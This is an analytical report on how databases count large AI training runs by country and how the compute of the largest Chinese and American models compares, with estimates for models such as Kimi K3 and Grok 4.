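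The staff's discretionary additions may correct some of these omissions, but they also make the set partly a record of what the staff consider important. Any bias in this selection also affects Stanford HAI's yearly national counts. Those counts are useful for comparing prominent models, but they don't measure how many large runs each country has carried out.

### The country rules

Epoch AI publishes a chart of large-scale models by country. It assigns a model to a country if all the model's developers are there, and labels it "Multinational" if they are in different countries. It counts an organisation with staff in several countries under the country of its headquarters. Epoch AI notes that this may understate the contribution of countries that have produced few large models.

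In its January 2025 analysis, the institute instead counted a model as Chinese if at least one of its developers had its headquarters in China. A model made jointly by an American company and a Chinese university would count as Chinese in that analysis but as "Multinational" on the country chart.

In the AI Index, Stanford HAI credits a model to every country where an author of the paper has an institutional affiliation, and warns that this can count a model twice. Many commercial models have no paper with a list of authors, so those presumably have to be assigned by company. The AI Index also lists Hong Kong separately from China.

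Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* gives two slightly inconsistent descriptions of how it assigns models to countries. The short description refers to the location of the authors' "primary organization", which implies one country per model. According to the processing note, a model with authors at different institutions can count toward several countries.

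In *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, Poleg adds up the estimated compute of notable models and divides each multinational model's compute equally among its countries. This avoids both double counting and a separate category for multinational models. A joint American and Chinese run of 10^25 FLOP would add 5×10^24 FLOP to each country's total.

To see how much the choice matters, suppose ten models are purely American, five are purely Chinese and two were made jointly by American and Chinese organisations.

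| Rule | Treatment of a joint model | American total | Chinese total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's country chart | "Multinational" | 10 | 5 |
| Epoch AI's January 2025 analysis | China | 10 | 7 |
| Stanford HAI, and Our World in Data's processing note | one for each country | 12 | 7 |
| Equal fractions, as in Poleg's chart | half for each country | 11 | 6 |

The same models can give an American lead of anywhere from 2 to 1 down to about 1.4 to 1, depending on how multinational models are assigned to countries. In practice the effect has been small at 10^23 FLOP, because only three of the 81 models on the April 2024 list were multinational. Two of those came from Google DeepMind, so at most one could have been a joint American and Chinese project.

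### Google DeepMind

The choice of rule affects the American total most in its treatment of Google DeepMind. DeepMind, a London company owned by Google, merged with Google Brain, Google's other main AI laboratory, in April 2023. Rahman and colleagues assigned DeepMind's pre-merger models to the United Kingdom and called the merged laboratory's models multinational.

The database now assigns Google DeepMind to both the United Kingdom and the United States. In the data behind Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Gemini 3 Pro and the other Gemini models have both country tags. Gopher and Chinchilla, which DeepMind released before the merger that formed Google DeepMind, have only the British tag, and PaLM, from Google Research, has only the American one.

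Google DeepMind has its head office in London and its parent company in California, so it is unclear which counts as its "headquarters" on the country chart. The text with the chart attributes 42 large-scale models to the United Kingdom. In April 2024 the country had only six, all from DeepMind before the merger, so the 42 probably include many Google DeepMind models.

The AI Index seems to do the opposite. For 2025 it credits Google, including DeepMind, with 12 notable models but the United Kingdom with only one. If every Google DeepMind model with a British author had counted for both countries, the British total should have been much higher. The totals for the seven places on the chart add up to 89, fewer than that year's 95 notable models, so there was probably little double counting. The published numbers look more like a count by company headquarters, despite the rule in the footnote.

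None of this changes China's total, but it can change the American one considerably. Six of the 33 models on Epoch AI's 2025 list came from Google DeepMind. Moving them to "Multinational" would reduce the American count above 10^25 FLOP from 26 to 20. A sum of compute can change even more. If each model's compute were split equally between its countries, the United Kingdom would get half of Gemini 1.0 Ultra's estimated 5×10^25 FLOP, and that half is more than the estimate for all of GPT-4.

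Counting these models as American makes the most sense for a comparison of China with the United States, because an American company owns the laboratory and pays for the runs. Someone studying where researchers work might reasonably count them differently.

### Training abroad and moving headquarters

Under all of these rules, a run's country depends on the developer or its authors, regardless of where the chips are. A Chinese company's training run in Malaysia therefore counts toward China's total.

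Chinese companies often do the demanding work of training in foreign data centres and serve their users from Chinese ones, a practice the industry calls 外训内推, or "train abroad, run at home". Data-centre staff described it as a common compromise in 华尔街见闻's *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*, an August 2026 article on the risks of renting computing power in Southeast Asia. Remote rental of this kind is mostly legal under current US export rules.

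A prominent example is Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models. On July 22, 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused Moonshot of training its model on a cluster of Nvidia GB300 chips in Thailand. His government wants to restrict such access. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) gives some support to the broader point that Moonshot depends on foreign data centres. It reports that the company expects the gap between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing.

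A Chinese company's training run on chips abroad should count as Chinese if the question is whether Chinese companies can produce large models, but not if it is whether China could carry out the same runs within its borders. Counts by headquarters therefore overstate China's domestic capacity. Epoch AI's *Records*, the guide to the database's fields, lists the type and number of chips and their power draw, but not the location of the data centre, so nobody can recount the runs by place of training from the database alone.

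Country totals can also change when a company moves its headquarters. Suppose a company in Beijing trains five large models and then moves to Singapore. If the database assigns models by current headquarters, all five count for Singapore, and China's cumulative total falls by five. If it uses the headquarters at the time of release, the five models stay Chinese and only later ones count for Singapore. The AI Index's author rule fixes the country at publication, at least for models with a paper.

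Epoch AI's headquarters rule does not specify the date on which a developer's location counts. The treatment of DeepMind suggests that the staff prefer to leave older runs under the country where the developer was based at the time, but that case was easier because the merged laboratory has its own name and entry. If a company moved without changing its name, the staff would have to decide explicitly how to assign its runs.

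### An American model on a Chinese base

Cursor, an American company that makes a coding tool, released the model Composer 2 in March 2026. According to the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor started with Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active. Cursor continued pre-training it on a large dataset of mostly code, then used reinforcement learning on programming tasks.

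Variants are usually counted as derivatives of their base model, so Cursor's Composer 2, which is built on Kimi K2.5, adds nothing to the American count. This works well when fine-tuning adds little compute to pre-training. But VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* reports that, according to Cursor's Lee Robinson, the Kimi base accounted for only about a quarter of the compute used to build Composer 2, with Cursor's own training making up the rest. For Composer 2.5, which has the same base, Cursor's *Composer* puts the company's share at 85%.

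On these shares, the added training is a large run in its own right. A model with 32 billion active parameters reaches 10^23 FLOP after about half a trillion training tokens, and developers now commonly use many trillions. Cursor's added training used three times the compute of the base, so it was almost certainly well above 10^23 FLOP. If the base took more than 2.5×10^24 FLOP, or about 13 trillion tokens (slightly fewer than DeepSeek used for V3), then Composer 2 passed 10^25 FLOP in total. The shares are Cursor's own figures, and it is unclear whether they include the compute used to generate answers during reinforcement learning.

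Leaving Composer 2 out ignores a large amount of American training, but counting all of it as American credits the United States with Moonshot's compute, which China's total already includes through Kimi K2.5. The cleanest solution is to assign only the new compute to the United States. The database has a field for fine-tuning compute, but most derived models can't be split this way because only 260 records have a figure in that field, well under half the number that name a base model.

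Cursor's next model should be easier to classify. Cursor said in *Introducing Composer 2.5* that it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute. Both developers are American, so every rule would assign the model to the United States.

Looser forms of dependence, such as training on another model's outputs, do not affect the counts. Gordon (2026) reports in *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* that the American company Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to generate early post-training data for its Inkling model. Anthropic has accused Moonshot and other Chinese developers of distilling its models. In both cases, the country label is that of the company that trained the model, even if some of the model's ability came from abroad.

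## How many large runs each country has reported

China's share of the known large models shrinks as the compute threshold rises. Above 10^23 FLOP, China and the United States have about the same number of models. Above 10^25 FLOP, the United States has more than six times as many, and the two models that Epoch AI listed above 10^26 FLOP in mid-2025 are both American.

The table gives the main counts, which all use Epoch AI's data. One is from *Artificial Intelligence*, in which Akimitsu (2026), an economist who studies AI supply chains, counted each year's "frontier models" by country.

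| Set of models | Data as of | Threshold | Country rule | China | United States | All | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's large-scale models, all years | early September 2025 | 10^23 FLOP | headquarters; joint models are "Multinational" | 169 | 151 | 453 | 37% |
| Akimitsu's "frontier models" of 2025 | July 2026 | probably 10^23 FLOP | nationality of the developer | 79 | 68 | 164 | 48% |
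| Stanford HAI's notable models of 2025 | February 12, 2026 | none | authors' institutions; a joint model can count twice | 30 | 50 | 95 | 32% |
| Epoch AI's list of the largest models, all years | mid-2025 | 10^25 FLOP | headquarters, with Google DeepMind as American | 4 | 26 | 33 | 12% |
| The same list | mid-2025 | 10^26 FLOP | the same | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0% |

Stanford HAI and Our World in Data list Hong Kong separately from China, but it had only one notable model in 2025, so leaving it out makes little difference to China's total.

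### Above 10^23 FLOP

Epoch AI publishes the numbers behind its chart of large-scale models by country. They make sense only as the edges of bands in a stacked chart, because as national totals the final values would give the United Kingdom 453 models and China 169. Subtracting each edge from the next gives the number of models in each band.

| Band | Upper edge, early September 2025 | Models in the band | Share |
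|---|---|---|---|
| China | 169 | 169 | 37% |
| United States | 320 | 151 | 33% |
| Multinational | 383 | 63 | 14% |
| Other countries | 444 | 61 | 13% |
| United Kingdom | 453 | 9 | 2% |

The values are smoothed averages, so a band could be off by about one model.

Akimitsu's yearly totals support this reading. The top edge of the chart rises by 119 during 2023 and by 166 during 2024, and Akimitsu reports 121 and 168 models for those years. Akimitsu used a later version of the data, so the match is not an independent check on the counts.

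It also suggests what Akimitsu means by "frontier models", which the paper does not define. They are almost certainly the models above 10^23 FLOP. They can't be Epoch AI's frontier set, which had only 138 models for all years combined in November 2026. Most models above 10^23 FLOP used far less compute than the largest runs of their time, so we can learn little from China's 48% about the frontier in the usual sense.

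The text accompanying Epoch AI's chart doesn't match the chart data. According to the text, over half the models are American and a quarter are Chinese, but in the chart data the American share was never much above 40% from 2022 on. The text also lists 42 models for the United Kingdom, compared with 9 in the chart data. The text is probably older or uses a different rule for assigning models to countries.

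China's lead of 169 to 151 depends on counting 63 models separately as "Multinational". The one dated January 2020 in the chart data must be Meena, which Google developed alone. Some of the other 62 are probably American by any ordinary standard too. If all 63 were, the United States would have 214 models, or 47% of the total, and would lead China by 45. The true American total is between 151 and 214, so the data do not show which country is ahead in the cumulative count.

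The same subtraction gives the number of models released each year.

| Year of release | China | United States | Multinational | Elsewhere | All | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2 | 11 | 12 | 6 | 31 | 6% |
| 2023 | 45 | 38 | 12 | 24 | 119 | 38% |
| 2024 | 58 | 59 | 25 | 24 | 166 | 35% |
| 2025, to early September | 62 | 42 | 11 | 9 | 124 | 50% |

China reported almost no large training runs in 2022, but roughly as many as the United States in 2023. In 2025 it reported more, 62 to 53, even if every multinational model counts as American.

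Akimitsu's figures for all of 2025 also put China ahead, but by a smaller margin, with 79 models to 68 for the United States. The other 17 models are fewer than the 20 that the chart data had outside the two countries by September. Some of the multinational models must therefore have moved into a national total, most likely the American one. Akimitsu has only 23 models for 2026 up to July and rightly treats that year as provisional.

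Model families account for part of China's lead in 2025. On a single date at the end of April, the Chinese total rises by eight. This matches the release of Alibaba's Qwen3, which came in eight sizes. The smallest has 0.6 billion parameters, and if Alibaba trained it on 36 trillion tokens, like the 1.7-billion version, its training compute was:

6 × (0.6 × 10^9) × (36 × 10^12) ≈ 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP

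Even the smallest Qwen3 model counts as a large-scale model. Each size had its own pre-training run, so a count of runs should include all eight. But one company can easily change a national total at this threshold. Counting Qwen3 as a single entry would lower China's total from 62 to 55, about level with the 53 American and multinational models. Merging American model families in the same way would lower the 53 too.

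Late discoveries have also changed the totals a great deal. By April 2024 Rahman and colleagues had found 42 models from 2023, and by September 2025 the number known had almost tripled. Their list had 81 models in all, of which 19 (23%) were Chinese. The later data include 204 models released by April 2024, of which about 65 (32%) were Chinese. Some of the additions had been on the April 2024 list of unconfirmed models, and others were new finds. Recent totals are probably too low because some models have yet to be found or confirmed, and China's share may be too low as well.

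### Notable models, and a mistake in comparing editions

Stanford HAI counted 95 notable models in 2025, of which 50 came from the United States, 30 from China and 5 from South Korea. A few companies account for much of the national totals. OpenAI released 19 of the models, Google 12 and Alibaba 11.

The 2025 edition of the AI Index listed 15 notable models from China for 2024. The 2026 edition reports that the number of notable models fell in every major region in 2025. If China's total fell to 30, its revised total for 2024 must have been above 30, more than twice the number first published. Comparing the two editions therefore doesn't show that China's output doubled in a year.

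The figures differ because Epoch AI's staff keep adding older models to the database. The 15 was an early count for 2024, and the revised figure includes models found during another year of searching. Stanford HAI warns that its yearly counts may not match those in earlier editions.

The reported decline is also somewhat uncertain, because it compares a 2024 total that had a year to grow with a 2025 total taken only six weeks after the year ended. Comparing the two early counts, 15 and 30, would give both years about the same time for late additions. That comparison would be fair if the search and criteria had stayed the same, but the early count for 2024 missed more than half of China's models, which suggests that coverage was poor then. The next edition's figure for 2025 will be more informative. For now, the 30 to 50 split within one edition is more reliable than any trend between editions.

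### Above 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP

Epoch AI's mid-2025 list includes 33 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Their developers are headquartered in four countries, counting Google DeepMind as American.

| Country | Developer | Models | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | OpenAI | GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.5, o1, o3, Sora | 8 |
| United States | Google DeepMind | Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 2.0 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Veo 2, Veo 3 | 6 |
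| United States | Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4 | 5 |
| United States | Inflection AI | Inflection-2, Inflection-2.5 | 2 |
| United States | Meta | Llama 3.1 405B, Llama 4 Behemoth | 2 |
| United States | xAI | Grok-2, Grok-3 | 2 |
| United States | Nvidia | Nemotron-4 340B | 1 |
| China | Zhipu AI | GLM-4, GLM-4-Plus | 2 |
| China | ByteDance | Doubao-pro | 1 |
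| China | Huawei | Pangu Ultra | 1 |
| France | Mistral | Mistral Large, Mistral Large 2 | 2 |
| Saudi Arabia | Aramco | Metabrain | 1 |

OpenAI alone has twice as many models on the list as all of China. Because China has only four, adding or removing a few models would noticeably change its share. GLM-4 and Pangu Ultra have estimates of 1.2×10^25 and 1.1×10^25 FLOP. Raising the threshold by a quarter would remove both, along with four of the other 29 models, and lower China's share from 12% to 7%. Adding Kling and Seedance, the Chinese video models that Epoch AI could not rule out, would instead raise it to 17%.

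Only two models on the list have estimates above 10^26 FLOP. Grok-3 is at 4.6×10^26. Epoch AI estimates Claude Opus 4 at 1.5×10^26, but with a probable range of 5×10^25 to 2×10^26, so it may fall below the threshold. Grok 4, which is not on the list, is a third American model at this level.

These figures are more than a year old. The compute used in the largest runs grows about fivefold a year, so both countries have probably added models above 10^25 FLOP since then, and the list is a poor guide to the number in late 2026.

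### Why China's share shrinks as the threshold rises

The share at 10^23 FLOP dates from September 2025 and the share at 10^25 from a few months earlier, but this explains almost none of the gap. In mid-June 2025 the chart data included 157 Chinese models above 10^23 FLOP, 36% of the total. Four models above 10^25 FLOP would be about one in 39 of those 157. For the United States, the proportion was about one in eight if all the multinational models count as American and one in seven if none do. The second figure excludes Google DeepMind's models from the counts at both thresholds.

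Chinese developers' known runs therefore tend to be smaller than American ones. Only the few largest runs in each country pass a high threshold, so a moderate difference in typical size leads to a large difference in how many runs pass it.

Qwen2.5 72B and Yi-Lightning were trained with just under 10^25 FLOP, and Hunyuan-Large and DeepSeek-V3 with about a third of that. Lowering the threshold from 10^25 to 3×10^24 FLOP would double China's count with these four models alone. The United States would gain models too, including two Llama models with 70 billion parameters, but the comparison would look less lopsided. Much of the drop in China's share therefore happens between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, and a table with only round thresholds doesn't show where in that range.

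The United States' head start explains very little of its lead in the cumulative count. Four of the 33 models came out in 2023 (GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, Inflection-2 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra), before any Chinese model on the list. Leaving them out raises China's share only from 12% to 14%.

The search method may explain more, since ByteDance was the only Chinese company whose releases Epoch AI reviewed exhaustively. But a few missed models wouldn't close the gap, because China would have needed eight more on the list just to reach 29%. Some runs may also have been kept secret, and others may never have happened because access to chips was limited.

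### Why a fixed threshold drifts away from the frontier

A fixed threshold becomes easier to pass every year because chips get cheaper and developers spend more. When Rahman and colleagues published their list in 2024, they expected that by 2026 the largest models would use more than 1,000 times as much compute as a 10^24 FLOP run. The largest known run, Grok 4, used about 500 times as much. Public evidence suggests that growth has been a little slower than they expected, but a run of 10^24 FLOP is still far smaller than the largest runs.

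In May 2025 Epoch AI projected how quickly the number of models above each threshold would grow. It first estimated the largest run of each future year from investment in chips, the computing power each dollar buys and the length of the run. In the median scenario, the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year until 2030, when its chips and other hardware cost $200 billion. The number of notable models with known compute grows by 18% a year, reaching 162 in 2030.

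The staff then drew a size for each of these models at random from a distribution based roughly on past years, when a few models each year came close to the largest run and many more were far smaller. In the projection for 2030, 11 models use more than a tenth of the compute of the largest. The staff counted how many models exceeded the threshold, and the figures below are cumulative totals above 10^26 FLOP.

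| Scenario | By the start of 2027 | By the start of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative: spending on the largest run levels off | about 10 | 61 |
| Median: recent trends continue | about 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive: investment booms and spreads to more developers | about 80 | 528 |

The scenarios differ almost ninefold by 2030, so the exact numbers deserve little weight. The staff lowered the investment figures after finding that the first versions implied unreasonable demand for electric power. But even in the conservative scenario, the number of models above 10^26 FLOP grows sixfold in three years. Epoch AI did not divide the projection by country. The projection covers only notable models, so it would miss many ordinary ones once 10^26 FLOP is far below the frontier.

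Drift makes countries' counts look more alike over time. If China's largest runs stayed at a tenth of the size of the American ones, China would pass 10^26 FLOP about 17 months after the United States. A few years later, both countries would have dozens of models above 10^26, and their counts could be nearly equal even though the largest American runs were still ten times the size of China's.

A threshold that moves with the frontier avoids this. One option is to count only models trained with more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run, as Epoch AI does in its projection. The largest run on the mid-2025 list is Grok-3, which puts the cutoff at 4.6×10^25 FLOP. Six models with a numerical estimate exceed it. All six are American, though one of them, Llama 4 Behemoth, is unfinished.

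A moving threshold follows the frontier, but it depends heavily on a single run, whose size may itself be an estimate. In January 2025, the largest estimate on the list was 5×10^25 FLOP, for Gemini 1.0 Ultra, so the cutoff would have been 5×10^24. At least five Chinese models passed it: GLM-4, GLM-4-Plus, Doubao-pro, Qwen2.5 72B and Yi-Lightning. A month later, the American model Grok-3 raised the cutoff ninefold, and China's count fell to zero even though the Chinese models had not changed.

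For a trend over several years, the bigger problem is that the threshold stays fixed while the largest runs grow. China's share of new models above 10^23 FLOP rose from 6% in 2022 to about half in 2025. At fivefold annual growth, the largest runs became about 125 times larger over the same three years. The rise in China's share shows that Chinese developers now carry out many runs of a size that was rare in 2022, but it is weak evidence that they have gained on the largest American runs.

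## How the largest Chinese and American runs compare in size

The largest known American run, xAI's Grok 4, used roughly 12 to 50 times as much training compute as Kimi K3, the July 2026 model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The range is wide because Moonshot has not said how many tokens it trained K3 on. Some Chinese runs may have been larger than K3, but the evidence for their sizes is weaker. In January 2025, Epoch AI estimated that China's largest runs were about two years behind the rest of the world's in size and that the gap was growing.

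### Epoch AI's comparison of January 2025

Epoch AI took a snapshot of its database on January 7, 2025, and divided the models into Chinese ones, including joint projects, and all others. Its staff removed models that were fine-tuned separately from their base, along with AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, which they treated as outliers. They then kept every model that was among the ten largest runs in its group when it came out (the "rolling top 10"). Of these, they selected the language and multimodal models released since 2018, which left 49 Chinese models and 60 others.

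The order of the last two steps matters. Before 2020 the largest runs were often game-playing or image systems, and language models were still catching up with them. Choosing the top ten first leaves out those early language models, whose rapid growth would have made frontier growth look faster than it was.

The description seems to be wrong that 2,233 models remained after the staff dropped those without a release date or a compute figure. In November 2026, the much larger database had only 1,429 models with a compute figure. Perhaps the staff dropped most of the models without one at a later step. Such an error would not affect the 49 and 60.

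The staff plotted each AI model's compute on a logarithmic scale against its release date and fitted straight lines, whose slopes give constant yearly growth factors. Each group's line could have at most one bend, where it could also jump upwards. They tried a bend in every month that left at least ten AI models on either side, and chose among the candidate fits mainly by the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a score that improves with a closer fit and worsens with extra parameters. When two candidates scored almost the same, they preferred the one that better predicted AI models left out of the fit.

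For China, they chose a line that bends in October 2021 and then rises 2.9-fold a year, and for the other group, a single straight line that rises 4.8-fold a year. They also reported results using only the single largest run in each group, and results using the lowest BIC score as the only criterion for choosing the line. The last column of the table gives the ratio of the two growth rates.

| Fit | China, growth per year | Elsewhere, growth per year | Growth of the gap per year |
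|---|---|---|---|
| Ten largest runs, preferred fit | 2.9× | 4.8× | 1.66× |
| Single largest run, since late 2021 | 3.1× | 4.2× | 1.35× |
| Ten largest runs, lowest BIC score | 3.5× | 4.3× | 1.23× |

The gap grows in all three fits, so the direction is fairly certain, but the speed is not. The gap doubles in about 17 months at the first pair of rates and in more than three years at the last. Epoch AI called the results "not highly sensitive" to using one run instead of ten. That is fair for the growth rates, but a modest change in the two rates makes a large difference to how fast the gap grows.

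The comparison also sets China against all other countries, not just the United States. This probably makes little difference for the largest runs, since 26 of the 29 non-Chinese models on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP were American, counting Google DeepMind as American.

### Ratios and delays

"Two years behind" can mean two things. Epoch AI meant that Chinese runs, growing at their own rate, would need about two years to reach the size that runs elsewhere had already reached. One could also look backwards and ask how long ago runs elsewhere were the size that Chinese runs are now. Both delays come from the same formula:

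delay in years = log(ratio of sizes) ÷ log(growth per year)

The forward delay uses China's growth rate, and the backward delay uses the growth rate of runs elsewhere. In January 2025, the forward delay was two years, which at China's 2.9-fold annual growth corresponds to a size ratio of 2.9², or about 8.4. Runs elsewhere, growing 4.8-fold a year, had grown by that ratio in only 16 months, which is the backward delay. Both figures are valid, but the backward delay describes past growth, while the forward delay is a forecast that holds only if Chinese growth continues at the same rate.

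Using the fit with the lowest BIC, Epoch AI estimated the forward delay at 1.5 years, which corresponds to a ratio of about 6.5. The next table shows both fits extended by two years.

| Date | Ratio, preferred fit | Forward delay | Backward delay | Ratio, lowest-BIC fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 8.4 | 2.0 years | 1.4 years | 6.5 |
| January 2026 | 14 | 2.5 years | 1.7 years | 8.0 |
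| January 2027 | 23 | 2.9 years | 2.0 years | 9.9 |

Under the preferred fit, the ratio nearly triples in two years, while the backward delay grows by only about eight months. Quoting the ratio therefore makes the gap sound more alarming than quoting the delay.

These are distances between trend lines. For individual runs, the ratio depends on which Chinese run is used. In January 2025 the largest run outside China with a numerical estimate was Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at 5×10^25 FLOP. The largest Chinese estimate was 3.6×10^25, for Zhipu AI's GLM-4-Plus, which would make the ratio only 1.4, but that estimate is imputed from benchmark scores. The largest Chinese run of the time with published parameter and training token counts was probably Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B, at 7.9×10^24, which gives a ratio of 6.3, close to the trend lines. It seems more sensible to rely on the documented run.

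### The American record since January 2025

A month after the snapshot, xAI released Grok 3, which was trained with an estimated 4.6×10^26 FLOP. That was nine times the previous record, and it raised the ratio of the largest American run to Qwen2.5 72B from 6 to 58. Grok 4 followed in July 2025 at about 5×10^26 FLOP. The two Grok estimates differ by much less than the likely error in either, so the runs are best treated as tied.

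Grok 4 was still the largest run that Epoch AI listed in September 2026, and the known American record had barely moved for a year and a half. Any growth rate therefore depends heavily on its end date. From Gemini 1.0 Ultra in December 2023 to Grok 4 in July 2025, the record grew tenfold in 19 months, or 4.3-fold a year, which is almost exactly the January 2025 trend for the single largest run. Measured up to September 2026, the same tenfold increase is spread over 33 months, and the rate falls to 2.3-fold a year.

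American developers are still buying computation. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic's spending on compute grows about fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, and Anthropic's bill for July to September 2026 came to almost $10 billion. Much of that money pays for serving users and for experiments, so it doesn't prove that anyone has trained a model with more compute than Grok 4. But it does make it more likely that developers stopped disclosing their largest runs than that those runs stopped growing. If the largest American run had kept growing at 4.2-fold a year after Grok 4, it would have reached about 2×10^27 FLOP by July 2026.

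### How large was Kimi K3?

Moonshot announced K3 on July 16, 2026, and released the weights later that month. The launch post, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), describes a mixture-of-experts model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and the technical report puts the active parameters at 104.2 billion. Calculating the training compute from the active parameters also requires the number of training tokens. Moonshot did not publish that number, the number of chips, or the chip-hours, according to 华尔街见闻's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, a Chinese explainer of K3's pre-training.

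The usual formula gives the compute per token:

6 × (104.2 × 10^9) ≈ 6.3 × 10^11 FLOP

K3's training run therefore passes 10^25 FLOP after 16 trillion tokens and 10^26 after 160 trillion. *Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on K3's predecessor, gives 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.0×10^24 FLOP. If Moonshot trained K3 on the same number of tokens, the run used 9.7×10^24 FLOP. This is a reasonable lower bound, since it would be odd to use fewer tokens for a much larger model. With the 36 trillion tokens Alibaba used for Qwen3, K3's run would have used 2.3×10^25 FLOP.

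Chip counts give a second estimate, but the reports conflict. The Next Web, citing Bloomberg, reports that Moonshot trained K3 on 20,000 Nvidia chips from Alibaba's cloud. Several people told Bloomberg that these were H200s. Alibaba denied supplying H200s and declined to name the chip, but did not deny the arrangement. The explainer on 华尔街见闻 guesses that Moonshot's resources are similar to DeepSeek's, with thousands of H100-generation chips.

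An H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as an H100, whose peak for 16-bit numbers is about 990 trillion FLOP per second, according to *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. The chips could also have been H20s, which Nvidia slowed to about 15% of that speed for the Chinese market. The model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, mentions running several of K3's benchmark tests on H20s, so Moonshot certainly has some. The table compares these possibilities, and its last column gives the number of training tokens that would produce the same total.

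| Assumption | Training compute | Tokens implied |
|---|---|---|
| As many tokens as Kimi K2 | 9.7×10^24 FLOP | 15.5 trillion |
| As many tokens as Qwen3 | 2.3×10^25 FLOP | 36 trillion |
| 20,000 H20s, 90 days, 40% utilisation | 9.2×10^24 FLOP | 15 trillion |
| 5,000 H100-class chips, 90 days, 40% utilisation | 1.5×10^25 FLOP | 25 trillion |
| 20,000 H200s, 60 days, 30% utilisation | 3.1×10^25 FLOP | 49 trillion |
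| 20,000 H200s, 90 days, 40% utilisation | 6.2×10^25 FLOP | 99 trillion |
| 20,000 H200s, 120 days, 50% utilisation | 1.0×10^26 FLOP | 164 trillion |

The last two rows would require far more tokens than the 36 trillion that Alibaba reported for Qwen3. Moonshot probably didn't spend three or four months using the whole cluster for the main run, since it also needed chips for experiments and reinforcement learning. It may instead have repeated data or generated a lot of it, but that seems less likely. A range of 1×10^25 to 4×10^25 FLOP covers the more plausible cases, and a sensible middle value is about 2×10^25, roughly the estimated size of GPT-4.

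The formula could somewhat underestimate K3's training compute, because it leaves out attention and Moonshot built the model to handle texts of up to a million tokens. In 69 of its 93 layers, K3 reduces the attention computation by using a fixed-size summary of earlier tokens, but the other 24 layers still compare each token with every earlier one. If Moonshot used very long texts for only a small part of pre-training, as Meta did with Llama 3.1, the underestimate is probably small.

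The formula also leaves out the reinforcement learning, which was extensive. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, Moonshot trained nine teacher models, covering three subject areas at three levels of reasoning effort, then distilled them into one. Across training and evaluation, it created 51.2 million sandboxes, small isolated computers in which the model practises tasks. No FLOP figure is public for this work, but even if it doubled the total, the middle estimate would stay below 5×10^25.

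Moonshot may also have a second cluster. Besides the US government's accusation about the cluster in Thailand, a person familiar with Moonshot told Bloomberg that the company has a way to obtain Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips through Southeast Asia. If Moonshot used Blackwell chips for K3's pre-training, the estimates based on 20,000 older chips are too low, but the estimates based on tokens would not change.

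Moonshot claims a 2.5-fold improvement in "scaling efficiency" over K2, meaning that K3's design needs about 2.5 times less compute than K2's to reach the same performance. A run of 2×10^25 FLOP might therefore do as well as a K2-style run of 5×10^25 FLOP, but the claim does not change the amount of compute used, so none of these figures should be adjusted for it. Dividing the American lead by 2.5 would also be wrong, because American developers have improved their methods too. The claim is consistent with what Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, said at the World Economic Forum, as quoted by Fortune (2026): "We knew we didn't have the luxury to simply scale up compute."

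### Other large Chinese runs

DeepSeek-V3, the best-known Chinese run, was never the largest. It used 3.3×10^24 FLOP, less than half the compute of Qwen2.5 72B, which came out three months earlier. Starting a trend line from DeepSeek-V3 would make later Chinese growth look much faster than it was.

| Model | Release | Training compute | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B (Alibaba) | September 2024 | 7.9×10^24 FLOP | small |
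| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3×10^24 FLOP | small |
| Pangu Ultra (Huawei) | April 2025 | 1.1×10^25 FLOP | small |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot) | July 2025 | 3.0×10^24 FLOP | small |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2026 | 4×10^24 to 1.1×10^25 FLOP | tokens assumed |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | July 2026 | 1×10^25 to 4×10^25 FLOP | tokens assumed |

DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, but only 49 billion of them are active, less than half as many as in K3. The range in the table assumes between 15 and 36 trillion training tokens. The model would need 340 trillion to reach 10^26 FLOP.

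Alibaba said that Qwen3-Max, from September 2025, was trained on 36 trillion tokens and has more than a trillion parameters, but did not say how many are active. With 46 billion active parameters, about as many as DeepSeek V4 Pro has, the run would have just reached 10^25 FLOP. Reaching 10^26 would have taken more than 460 billion, which is implausible for a mixture-of-experts model with roughly a trillion parameters in total. Days after K3, Alibaba previewed the larger Qwen3.8-Max, with 2.4 trillion parameters. If it has the same active share as K3 and Alibaba again used 36 trillion tokens, the run comes to about 1.9×10^25 FLOP, so it could be slightly smaller or slightly larger than K3's.

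China's largest documented training run has grown more slowly than the country's earlier trend of 3.1-fold a year. Continuing that trend from Qwen2.5 72B in September 2024 would have led to a run of about 6.3×10^25 FLOP by July 2026. K3 would have needed about 100 trillion training tokens to reach that size. The documented Chinese record is 2×10^25 FLOP, which implies growth of only about 1.7-fold a year. If GLM-4-Plus or ByteDance's Doubao-pro was as large as Epoch AI lists it, the record has hardly grown at all since 2024.

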